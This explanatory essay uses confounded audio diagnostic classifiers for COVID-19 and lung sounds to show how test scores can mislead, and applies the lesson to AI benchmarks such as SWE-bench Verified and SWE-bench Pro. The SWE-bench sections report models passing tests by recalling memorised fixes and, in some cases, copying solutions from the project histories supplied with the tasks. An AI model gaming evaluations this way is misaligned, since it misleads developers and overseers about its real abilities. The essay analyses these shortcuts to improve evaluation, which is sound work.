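# What confounded audio diagnostic classifiers teach about validating AI capability claims

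## Audio diagnosis by machine and what its scores mean

An audio diagnostic classifier is a program that uses a recording of a person coughing, breathing or speaking to estimate whether they have a particular disease. Before 2020, researchers had built such programs for whooping cough, pneumonia, asthma and tuberculosis. When COVID-19 arrived, laboratory tests were scarce and slow, and most people owned a phone with a microphone. Between 2020 and 2022, dozens of groups reported that software could identify infected people by sound, some with scores that rivalled those of laboratory tests. Later studies found that much of this accuracy could come from whom the researchers had recruited, where, and what recording device was used, rather than from the disease.

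The episode matters for AI beyond medicine because developers and outside evaluators assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in a similar way. They give a model tasks, count its successes, and infer an ability that nobody can observe directly. Cough classifiers are a good case to study because they are small, the claim about each person is definite, and a swab test can usually check it.

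### From a cough to a prediction

*Respiratory Diseases Diagnosis Using Audio Analysis and Artificial Intelligence* (Kapetanidis, Kalioras and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 75 studies, divides audio diagnosis into preparing the signal, extracting features and classifying.

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), a large study for the UK government, used 16,000 measurements a second, so a five-second clip is a list of 80,000 numbers. To prepare a clip, software filters out noise, cuts silences and divides the sound into pieces of equal length.

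A raw list of pressures is hard to learn from, so the next step turns it into something with visible structure. One option is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, pitch along the other and brightness for loudness. To make one, the software takes short slices of the sound, computes how much energy each slice has in each band of pitch, and lays the slices side by side. In the older method, engineers choose what to measure, such as how often the sound wave crosses zero or how much the loudness of a voice varies from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. Coppock and colleagues used a standard set of 6,373 such measurements for their simplest model.

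The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in the picture or the measurements and outputs a single number, which the researchers read as the probability of infection. This output is worthless until the classifier is trained. In training, researchers feed in recordings labelled "infected" or "not infected", compare each output with the label, and change the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. Kapetanidis and colleagues note that deep neural networks merge feature extraction and classification, so the network works out its own features from the spectrogram. This saves labour, and it also means that no engineer chose what the network responds to.

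Training strengthens whatever pattern separates recordings with one label from recordings with the other, whether or not that pattern has anything to do with lungs or a virus.

A large network can memorise its training recordings, so researchers hold some recordings back from training, often a fifth, and compute the score on those alone. All of a person's recordings have to be in the same set. Some early papers had the same participants in both sets, which *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2021) lists as a flaw. A network that has memorised a person's voice can then give the label it learned for that person.

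### The scores

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the output into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of infected people the test flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected people it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. A program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither figure means much without the other.

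Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, has a similar weakness. If nine people in ten are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate. Unweighted average recall (UAR) avoids this by computing the share of correct answers separately for each class and averaging those shares. With two classes, UAR is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The always-healthy program gets 50%, the same as random guessing would be expected to get.

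The measure that most of the literature reports is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves through all its values. The area has a simpler meaning, though. Pick one infected and one uninfected person at random: the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives the infected one the higher number. The definition in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) counts a tie as half a success:

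AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. All of these scores depend on the people tested as well as the classifier, so the same classifier can score very differently on another group.

### The wave of claims

Coppock and colleagues counted 93 papers published by July 2022 that reported evidence for detecting COVID-19 from audio. Scores were above 0.75 in 75 of them and above 0.90 in 44. Some of these scores are AUCs and others are F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, so the count is only a rough guide to the field's optimism. For coughs alone, Kapetanidis and colleagues found reported accuracies from 70% to 99%.

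The data behind these numbers varied enormously. Among nine well-known datasets that Coppock and colleagues tabulate, one has nearly 140,000 participants, another has 91, of whom 14 were positive, and a third has ten, all positive. Several rely wholly or partly on participants' self-reports of infection. Even the dataset with 14 positives had yielded a good score, an F1 of 0.93. Han and colleagues recruited through an app with more than 36,000 users, took care to balance age, sex and language between the groups they compared, and got an AUC of 0.71.

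The most widely publicised claim came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) reported a classifier that detected 98.5% of infected people, including all those without symptoms. The university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* (MIT News), described plans for a free screening app, subject to approval by the US drug regulator. The BBC and The Economist were among the outlets that covered the research.

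The team set up a website in April 2020 and asked volunteers anywhere in the world to cough into their device and answer ten multiple-choice questions. It used all 2,660 people who counted as positive and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives. It trained the model on 4,256 of these 5,320 people and tested it on the other 1,064. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Recognizes COVID-19 in the Sound of a Cough*, the group's first models got no further than about 70% accuracy. Accuracy jumped when the researchers tried a design they already had for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It joins three neural networks, each already trained on another task: spotting the word "them" in audiobooks, recognising emotions in actors' speech, and telling English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs.

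The headline figures are in the paper, but they need some unpacking.

- The 98.5% is a sensitivity, and it applies only to people who had taken an official test. Specificity for that group was 94.2% and the AUC 0.97. The accuracy was 97.1%, although Laguarta and colleagues also write of "98.5% accuracy" in their discussion.
- The 100% for people without symptoms came with a specificity of 83.2%, so the classifier also flagged about one in six of the uninfected. Among 10,000 people without symptoms of whom 100 are infected, that would mean 100 correct alarms and about 1,660 false ones.
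- Most of the positives had no official test behind them. A January 2021 review of the study, Johns Hopkins NCRC's *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis using only Cough Recordings*, puts the share at 13%, with 28% relying on a doctor's assessment and 59% on the person's own. MIT News nevertheless described the positives as people "confirmed to have Covid-19".

That last point allows a rough estimate of how many people are behind the headline result. Thirteen per cent of 2,660 is about 350, so if the test set had a proportional fifth of them, it held about 70 officially tested positives. A sensitivity of 98.5% then means one missed case. The three percentages for this group are consistent only if about two-thirds of it was positive, which adds about 35 negatives and two false alarms. So the best-known result in the field probably comes from around a hundred people. If the infected people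 without symptoms had all tested positive, as MIT News wrote, they were a subset of those 70. Detecting everyone in a small group is limited evidence of perfect sensitivity, since 20 out of 20, for example, is still compatible with a true sensitivity of 86%. It is also a little unclear how people without symptoms entered the data, since the selection rule required symptoms that had lasted until the recording. Presumably the rule applied only to people who had symptoms.

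Han and colleagues cite the perfect result as a sign of possible overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples. That is a reasonable worry about a complicated model, but the MIT team computed its scores on people it had kept out of training, where simple memorising should fail. A network that relied on a cue present in both the training and test data would still score well.

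The classifier could have relied on several cues other than disease. Of its three networks, the one that contributed most to the COVID-19 result had first learned to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, with 86% accuracy. Laguarta and colleagues treat this network as a marker of the lungs and airways, but it could also have picked up clues to where people lived, which in the spring of 2020 had a good deal to do with whether they were infected. They also write that volunteers could use many kinds of device, "reducing any possible device specific bias". Devices could still bias the result if infected and uninfected people used a different mix, and the Johns Hopkins reviewers pointed out that the study gave no results by device. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the classifier used any of these cues, because the recordings are not public.

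### A detector of phones

An invented example shows how much such a cue can affect a classifier's score. Suppose a study records 100 infected people, most of them on a hospital ward's tablet (device A), and 100 uninfected people, most of them at home on their own phones.

| | Device A | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 80 | 20 |
| Uninfected | 20 | 80 |

A program that only recognises the faint hiss of device A's microphone can output 1 if the hiss is there and 0 if not. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair an infected person with an uninfected person. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of these pairs, the infected person was on device A and the uninfected person was not, so the program ranks the pair correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400, it ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 3,200 are ties and count half. The AUC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

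For any yes-or-no cue the sum reduces to a short formula, in which the two shares are those of infected and of uninfected people who have the cue:

AUC = (1 + share of infected − share of uninfected) / 2 = (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.80

Sensitivity, specificity and UAR are also all 80%. These scores are better than those Han and colleagues got with real coughs, though the program contains no information about the disease. If half of each group uses device A, the formula gives (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.50. With a split of 95% to 5%, it would give 0.95.

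The device in this example is a confounder, which is something other than the target that is statistically tied to the label in the data. A shortcut is a confounder, or any other unintended cue, that a model uses to get the right answer. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain many confounders that a given model doesn't use. Confounders can also be more ordinary than microphone hiss. Among the volunteers whom Coppock and colleagues recruited, having any symptom predicted infection with an AUC of 0.85, which fell to 0.50 once they had balanced symptoms between the groups.

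A held-out test set cannot expose the phone detector if the researchers choose it at random, because a random draw roughly preserves the proportions of the pool it comes from. Suppose the study has 10,000 people in the same proportions and sets aside a random 2,000. About 1,000 of these will be infected, and about 800 of those, give or take a dozen or so, will have used device A. The same holds for the uninfected. The program therefore scores 0.80 on the test set too, within about 0.02. Another random split would give about the same score, and recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would only bring the score closer to 0.80. A random split tests whether a program will work on more people recruited in exactly the same way, and the phone detector will.

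Keeping each participant in only one data set does not stop a classifier from learning the recording conditions either. Perez-Espinosa, Timonet-Andreu and Andreu-Perez (2021), in *Bias and privacy in AI's cough-based COVID-19 recognition*, defended their own cough classifier against published criticism partly on the ground that no participant appeared in more than one of their data sets. This is good practice and prevents the classifier from recognising a voice it heard in training, but a new patient's recording on the same hospital tablet contains the same hiss. They had a better argument in how they collected the data, since participants had laboratory tests and health staff supervised on site. That addresses wrong labels, but it does not show whether infected and uninfected participants were recorded in the same rooms with the same equipment.

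Comparing people recorded on the same device would expose the phone detector. Among the people on device A, it gives everyone the same output, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. But this check requires somebody to have suspected the device and written down who used which. It can't catch cues that nobody wrote down, such as the echo of a hospital ward.

The 0.80 is calculated correctly, and the program does separate the two sets of recordings. The mistake is to read 0.80 as a measure of how well the program detects infection. Psychologists have long had the same trouble with tests of intelligence and personality, and they use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. According to Coppock and colleagues, a cough classifier would have to measure a feature of the sound that infection causes, that people could not report just as well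 themselves, and that is common among the infected and rare among everyone else. Subirana, of the MIT team, told MIT News that the team's result showed that infection changes how people produce sound even without symptoms. If that were true, it would produce a high score, but so would a difference in how the two sets were recorded, such as one being recorded on a tablet on a ward.

### The same inference with frontier models

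A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something, inferred from its test score. For example, a developer might announce that a model can reason about chemistry because it answered most of the chemistry questions on a benchmark. The reasoning can't be observed directly, any more than the acoustic trace of a virus can, and the score can have other causes. The training data may have included the questions or their answers, which is known as contamination. The wrong options may also be longer or clumsier than the right one, which can reveal the answer.

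A held-out test set is also a weaker safeguard for frontier models than it was for cough classifiers. The MIT team could at least list the 1,064 people it had kept out of training. A frontier model learns from a large part of the public internet, and even its developer can find it hard to establish which test questions, or near copies of them, were in the training data. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool may also leave a model scoring well below what it can do, whereas a cough classifier simply processes the recording it gets. Interpreting a benchmark score, like interpreting an AUC, therefore requires asking what else could have produced it, and which further test would come out differently if that were the cause.

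## Audits of recordings and of test questions

The simplest check on a score is to search the test material for anything, other than the target, that could reveal the label. This requires no new patients and often no access to the classifier, but it does require someone who has the records and thinks of the right thing to look for. In the best-documented case from the cough literature, someone did this only after a competition had ended.

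### The ComParE challenge

Interspeech, an annual conference on speech technology, hosts the Computational Paralinguistics Challenge (ComParE). In 2021, two of its tasks were to detect COVID-19, one from coughs and the other from speech. The organisers took the recordings from the University of Cambridge's crowdsourced collection, which Han and colleagues also used. Participants reported their own test results. The cough task had 725 recordings, 158 of them positive, and the speech task had 893, 308 of them positive.

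Teams received labelled recordings for training and unlabelled ones for the test, and nobody's voice was in both. Each team could submit at most five sets of predictions, a limit meant to stop teams from tuning their classifiers to the test set. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* (Coppock, Akman and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 teams registered and 19 submitted predictions. The winner of the cough task reached a UAR of 75.9%, about two points above the organisers' baseline, which used standard methods. No team beat the speech task's baseline of 72.1%.

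The organisers then found that some recordings had a low sample rate, which is the number of times per second that a device measures the sound. A recording can only contain pitches up to half its sample rate, so a clip made at less than 12,000 measurements per second (12 kHz) has nothing above 6,000 vibrations per second. Converting the clip to a higher rate later doesn't restore the missing pitches, so the top of its spectrogram stays blank. The cough task had 30 of these recordings and the speech task had 37, and all of them came from COVID-positive people. A classifier can learn to link the blank strip with COVID without learning anything about coughs.

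Early in the study, the survey was badly worded, and people could take the answer meant to say "tested negative" to mean "not tested". The organisers therefore excluded all the negatives from that period, since some of those people might never have taken a test, but kept the positives, which were not ambiguous. The early recording software also accepted low sample rates, and the study later changed it to accept only higher ones. As a result, every low-rate recording left in the data was positive. Excluding doubtful labels is normally good practice, but here it made a low sample rate a near-perfect clue to a positive label for about a fifth of the positive coughs.

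Most teams' classifiers labelled every low-rate test recording as positive. When the organisers removed those recordings from the test set, the cough baseline fell from 73.8% to 68.6% UAR and the speech baseline from 72.1% to 70.9%. The teams' scores also fell. The removed recordings were all positive, so removing them could not change the specificity. UAR is the average of specificity and sensitivity, so the cough baseline's 5.2-point fall came from a 10.4-point fall in sensitivity. The artefact's effect on the score was more than twice the winner's lead over the baseline.

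A rough calculation makes it unlikely that the low-rate recordings were just easy cases. If the cough baseline caught 65% of all positives and every low-rate one, a 10.4-point fall corresponds to about nine low-rate recordings among the 39 positives in the test set, and a detection rate of around 55% for the other 30. At that rate, a classifier that ignored the sample rate would catch all nine by luck about once in 200 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because some of the nine may be coughs from the same person and people who took part early may have been sicker. But it would be a strange coincidence if most of the teams were lucky on the same recordings.

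The corrected scores of 68.6% and 70.9% are still well above 50%, but they don't establish that the classifiers were detecting COVID-19. The organisers removed the low-rate recordings from the test, but the classifiers had already trained on data that contained them. In addition, all the negatives in the remaining recordings dated from the summer of 2020, and flu is rare in summer. A person in that dataset who coughed and felt ill was therefore more likely to have COVID-19 than a person with the same symptoms in the general population over a year, so a classifier could score higher by detecting illness in general. Coppock, Akman and colleagues recommend balancing future datasets on age, gender, symptoms, and the place and date of recording.

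The competition ran in the summer of 2021. In *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges*, an earlier version of the same report from February 2022, Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues (2022) disclosed the sample-rate problem and expressed regret that nobody had found it sooner. That version includes the chart of recording dates but does not discuss the summer negatives. The discussion was added only in the March 2023 version. So people who knew the data as well as anyone, and who were already looking for bias, published evidence of a second problem but did not discuss it in print for another year.

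The teams received no information about the participants, which the organisers concede made it hard for them to look for bias themselves. Their classifiers varied a good deal in design but tended to detect the same positives and miss the same ones. Combining the best classifiers by majority vote raised the score by only 0.3 points for coughs and 0.8 for speech. The organisers infer that the classifiers all relied on similar features of the sound. Similar results from nineteen teams on one dataset are therefore much weaker evidence than similar results from nineteen separate studies, because all the teams' classifiers could exploit the same flaw in the data.

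### One device for most of the lung sounds

Recordings that researchers make with stethoscopes can have the same problems as those that volunteers make with phones. The standard test for software that classifies lung sounds is the ICBHI database, released in 2017. It has 6,898 breathing cycles from 126 patients. Each cycle is labelled as normal or as containing crackles (short popping sounds), wheezes (whistling sounds) or both. Researchers made the recordings with four devices at seven positions on the chest and neck.

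In *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification*, Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas (2026) audited the database before training on it. One device, the AKGC417L microphone, supplied 63% of the cycles and over 80% of those labelled as crackles. Another device, with 594 cycles, appears only in the training data. The labels also vary with recording position. At the windpipe, 71% of cycles are normal, while the odds of crackles are two to four times as high at the back of the chest.

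The microphone that recorded over 80% of the crackles also recorded most of the other cycles, so it is only a weak cue for crackles. If it supplied 80% of the crackle cycles and 63% of all cycles, it supplied about 57% of the cycles without that label. The formula for a yes-or-no cue then gives a program that recognised only the microphone an AUC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.57) / 2, or about 0.62, which is slightly better than guessing. To judge how strong a cue is, readers of an audit need to know how common it is both with and without the label.

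A harder problem is that 122 of the 126 patients were recorded on only one device. The obvious way to separate the effect of the lungs from that of the microphone is to record the same patient on two microphones, but the database allows that comparison for only four people. Deleting the recordings from the most-used device, as the ComParE organisers deleted the low-rate clips, would remove nearly two-thirds of the data.

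Kontogiannis and colleagues gave their classifier the device and chest position used for each recording, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the breath. The best version raised the mean of sensitivity and specificity on the four-way task from 60.2% to 64.1%. They interpret this as the network adjusting for recording conditions, which may be right, but the score on this test set cannot confirm it. One microphone recorded over 80% of the crackles in both the training and test data, so a network that treated that microphone's name as a sign of crackles would also score higher.

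### From an available cue to a used one

Other collections have similar links. Recruitment route predicted infection in the UK government's data, and country and device were associated with the diagnosis in CODA, a tuberculosis cough dataset. An audit of any of these datasets can show that a shortcut was available, but by itself it usually can't show whether a given classifier used it.

The ComParE organisers had every team's prediction for every test recording, so they could check the results on the low-rate ones. For most published cough classifiers, nobody outside the original group has predictions for each recording. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 93 papers in the UK government study's tally describe a classifier that someone later re-tested individually. Akman, Coppock and colleagues (2022) did re-test one network, CIdeR, in *Evaluating the COVID-19 Identification ResNet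 (CIdeR)*. They ran it on three datasets and found that it performed close to chance on data from any collection it had not trained on. However, the researchers, several of whom had built the original, modified the network and trained it again, so they tested the design rather than the original trained network.

The audits give good reason to distrust high scores in the cough literature as a whole, because shortcuts were common and ordinary held-out tests do not catch them. They do not prove that any particular unexamined classifier was detecting phones or sample rates. Researchers can still defend a classifier by releasing its predictions alongside the device, date and place of each recording.

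A classifier can pass an audit and still rely on a confounding cue, because the study's records may not include that cue. Akman and colleagues suggest that participants who already knew they were infected may have sounded more afraid than the others, and machine learning can detect fear in a voice. They recommend recording people when they take the swab and before they know the result, which removes the cue without the need to measure it.

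### What 445 benchmarks have in common

An auditor can also examine the questions, reference answers and scoring rule of a language-model benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of this kind. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

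Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the tasks measure the ability in the benchmark's name. Most articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some of their questions from whatever was easy to obtain.

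That last habit can introduce shortcuts, as convenient recruitment does in medicine. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam is poor evidence of how well it would do on problems with awkward numbers.

The 16.0% and the 53.4% concern different failings, and fixing one may leave the other in place. Statistical tests account for chance in the choice of questions. The ComParE organisers published an uncertainty range for their cough baseline, from 66.0% to 82.6%. The range reflected the small size of the test set, but it didn't show that about a tenth of the sensitivity came from a software setting.

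Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist with eight parts:

1. Define the ability, including what falls outside it, and measure any sub-skills separately.
2. Measure only that ability, for instance by checking whether a model fails because of the answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, and check their quality.
4. If the tasks come from an older benchmark or exam, report its weaknesses and compare scores on both.
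5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some questions private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score.
7. Analyse the errors, and see whether they go with something other than the ability.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring rule are evidence for the claim.

The seventh item would have exposed the ComParE artefact if someone had applied it to the classifiers' right answers as well as the wrong ones, because the right answers were what revealed the sample rate.

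The review has three limitations. Two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The percentages describe what the articles report, so a benchmark may be a poor measure even if it is in the 53.4%, or a good one even if it is not. The review also covers conference papers, which leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves, including some they rely on heavily when announcing frontier models.

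### SWE-bench Verified

One such benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It has 500 programming problems, each based on a real issue reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then grade the change. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change has broken nothing else. OpenAI checked the problems more thoroughly than was typical of the 445. It had three engineers examine each of 1,699 candidates from an older benchmark and discarded those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

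In February 2026 the company abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. Its auditors took the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

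- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.
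- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, so a model that programmed better had almost no room to score higher.

The choice of problems also made the audit one-sided. OpenAI reviewed problems its own model had struggled with, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient would be more likely to turn up among the other 362 problems, which OpenAI did not review in the same way. There is some evidence that such tests exist. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR asked four maintainers of the original projects to review AI-written changes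 that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Their reviews covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Besides exact copies, it can also take the form of part of an answer, a discussion of the problem or, for software, release notes that describe the fix. Bean and colleagues point out that it can happen even when developers act in good faith. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because the projects, their fixes and the benchmark are all public.

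An auditor can find a suspicious sample rate by inspecting the audio files, but cannot detect contamination just by reading the test questions, because contamination also depends on what the model was trained on. Developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, so outside auditors usually have to look for signs of memorization in the model's output.

OpenAI automated this by giving GPT-5 the full details of each problem and up to 15 turns of conversation to get those details from three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model graded how much each reply revealed, a separate one checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer in its questions, and people read the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini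 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's identification number, produced the description and the exact fix.

These are examples, and OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized or how many points that was worth. Like an audit of recordings, then, the probe shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a model used it. There is evidence of use in one case. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had gained this setting around version 4.1, and decided to add it for that reason. A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since a model may benefit from having seen a solution without being able to recite it.

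The two faults also interact in a way not seen in ComParE, where the artefact could only raise scores. Overly strict tests lower the score of a model that solves the problem differently from the original fix, but a model that has memorised that fix reproduces the arbitrary function name and passes. Near the top of the scale, memorisation therefore raised scores, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the problems during training.

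Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier examined the benchmark and called its error rate "relatively low". *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where Epoch AI publishes models' results, still gives that estimate of 5–10%, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The 82 faulty problems OpenAI found are at least 16.4% of the benchmark. The two groups may have drawn the line between a hard problem and an unfair one differently. The page also describes precautions unrelated to the questions themselves. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems because the rest do not work reliably on its systems. It also blocks internet access and deletes each project's history after the reported issue, because that history contains the human solution.

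### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also taken from the history of real software. OpenAI's probe had found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

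An independent auditor also reviewed the whole set and, in a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The estimates vary partly because "broken" covers more than "unsolvable". OpenAI's count includes tasks whose tests are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Its engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%.

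The best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 75 broken ones, about a third of them. It could have done so because the tests were too thin, because it guessed the hidden requirements, or because it remembered the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project histories supplied with the tasks. This flaw most resembles the low-rate coughs, because the clue to the answer was in the test material itself. It is also easier to fix than contamination, since deleting the later history removes it for every model at once.

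The models may still have been able to program, but their scores had several causes, and an audit can rarely determine how much each contributed. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published ranking of coding models include an audit trail: the audit's results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaned subset of the problems. The ComParE organisers published a second score of this sort, 68.6%, alongside the original 73.8%. They could calculate it because they knew the sample rate of every recording. With contamination, there may be no equivalent record of which problems to remove, and those problems can differ from one model to the next.

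## Experiments that add a false cue or remove the real signal

An audit can find a shortcut in the data, but it usually can't show how much the shortcut raises the score. To measure that, researchers have to change the data and run the test again. They can add a cue of known strength and see how far the score rises. Or they can run a signal-removed test, deleting the part of the input that should carry the answer and checking whether the score drops to chance. If the score stays high, the model is getting the answer from something else in the data.

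### Biases built in on purpose

Han and colleagues trained and tuned the balanced classifier described earlier on 800 English speakers and tested it on 200 others, half of them infected. Using coughs, breathing and speech together, it had an AUC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 69%. They then trained and tested the same network design on deliberately bad selections of participants.

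| How they chose the data | Overall AUC | AUC within one group |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.71 | 0.73 (women) |
| Same people in training and test data | 0.80 | 0.70 (new speakers) |
| Uninfected people mostly women | 0.75 | 0.66 (women) |
| Italian speakers almost all infected | 0.77 | 0.61 (English speakers) |
| Uninfected people all over 39 | 0.80 | 0.70 (ages 40–49) |
| Uninfected people all under 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 (ages 16–39) |

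In the right-hand column, the infected and uninfected people come from the same group, so the added cue can't separate them.

Han and colleagues deliberately let the same people into both training and test data by shuffling recordings instead of participants. Of the 319 test recordings, 138 came from people the network had already heard. On those, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 78%. On the rest, its AUC was 0.70, almost the same as the controlled model's. The overall AUC of 0.80 combines both groups, but the network had become no better at classifying new people. The researchers attribute the gain to personal traits in the sound, though a person's recordings may also have been made on the same phone and in the same room.

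The experiment with women is more worrying because the overall AUC rose slightly, to 0.75, which is within the controlled model's uncertainty range (0.65 to 0.77). But Han and colleagues also report results for women alone. The biased model detected only 23% of infected women, compared with 71% for the controlled model, and correctly classified 93% of uninfected women. It had largely learned to treat a female voice as a sign of health.

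In this test set, men made 52% of the positive recordings and 10% of the negative ones. By the formula for a yes-or-no cue, a program that detected only whether the speaker was a man would have an AUC of (1 + 0.52 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.71. That happens to be the same AUC that the controlled model achieved by detecting illness.

In the language experiment, 48 of the 100 infected people in the test set spoke Italian, compared with two of the 100 uninfected. The model correctly classified 98% of the positive recordings from Italian speakers but none of the negative ones, of which there were only six. Among English speakers, its sensitivity was 25% and its specificity 81%. The cue was mostly in the speech, since the AUC rose from 0.61 in the controlled data to 0.77 with voice alone but hardly changed with coughs alone, going from 0.66 to 0.64. This is mildly reassuring about coughs, but the MIT team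 had trained a network to tell English from Spanish speakers by their coughs, so the result may depend on the network.

The oddest result was that the model made little use of age, even though it was a useful shortcut. All the uninfected people were under 40, so everyone aged 40 or over was infected. This older group made about 47% of the positive recordings, so predicting infection from the age cutoff alone would give an AUC of about 0.73, but the model scored 0.65.

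None of these biases raised the overall AUC above 0.80. The 0.90 in Han and colleagues' summary applies only to familiar speakers. Explaining the many published scores above 0.90 would require a more lopsided sample, several biases at once, or a cue that these experiments did not include.

### Alzheimer's disease from silence

Deleting the signal has an advantage: researchers don't need to guess the cue beforehand. A striking example comes from Alzheimer's research. The Pitt corpus contains recordings of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease, describing the same drawing to an interviewer. It is the largest public collection for detecting the disease from speech, and hundreds of papers cite it.

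Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, further trained wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech, to separate patients from healthy people. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements.) The classifier was right 97.2% of the time. The same method was right only 81% of the time on a Mandarin collection, which made them suspicious. So they used the timestamps in the Pitt transcripts to cut out all the speech, joined the remaining silences, and trained a new classifier on up to 35 seconds of silence per person. Its accuracy was 98.9%.

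Silence may contain medical information, since people with dementia tend to pause more, for example, and a microphone may pick up their breathing. Two further results make this an unlikely explanation for the accuracy on silence. On the Mandarin recordings, accuracy on silence was 57.3%. Calling everybody healthy would score 59% if the silent clips had the same mix of people as the whole collection. This comparison is weak on its own because each test set had only 13 clips. But on the Pitt recordings, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1% when Liu and colleagues filtered out steady background noise and evened out the volume, even though filtering noise does not shorten pauses.

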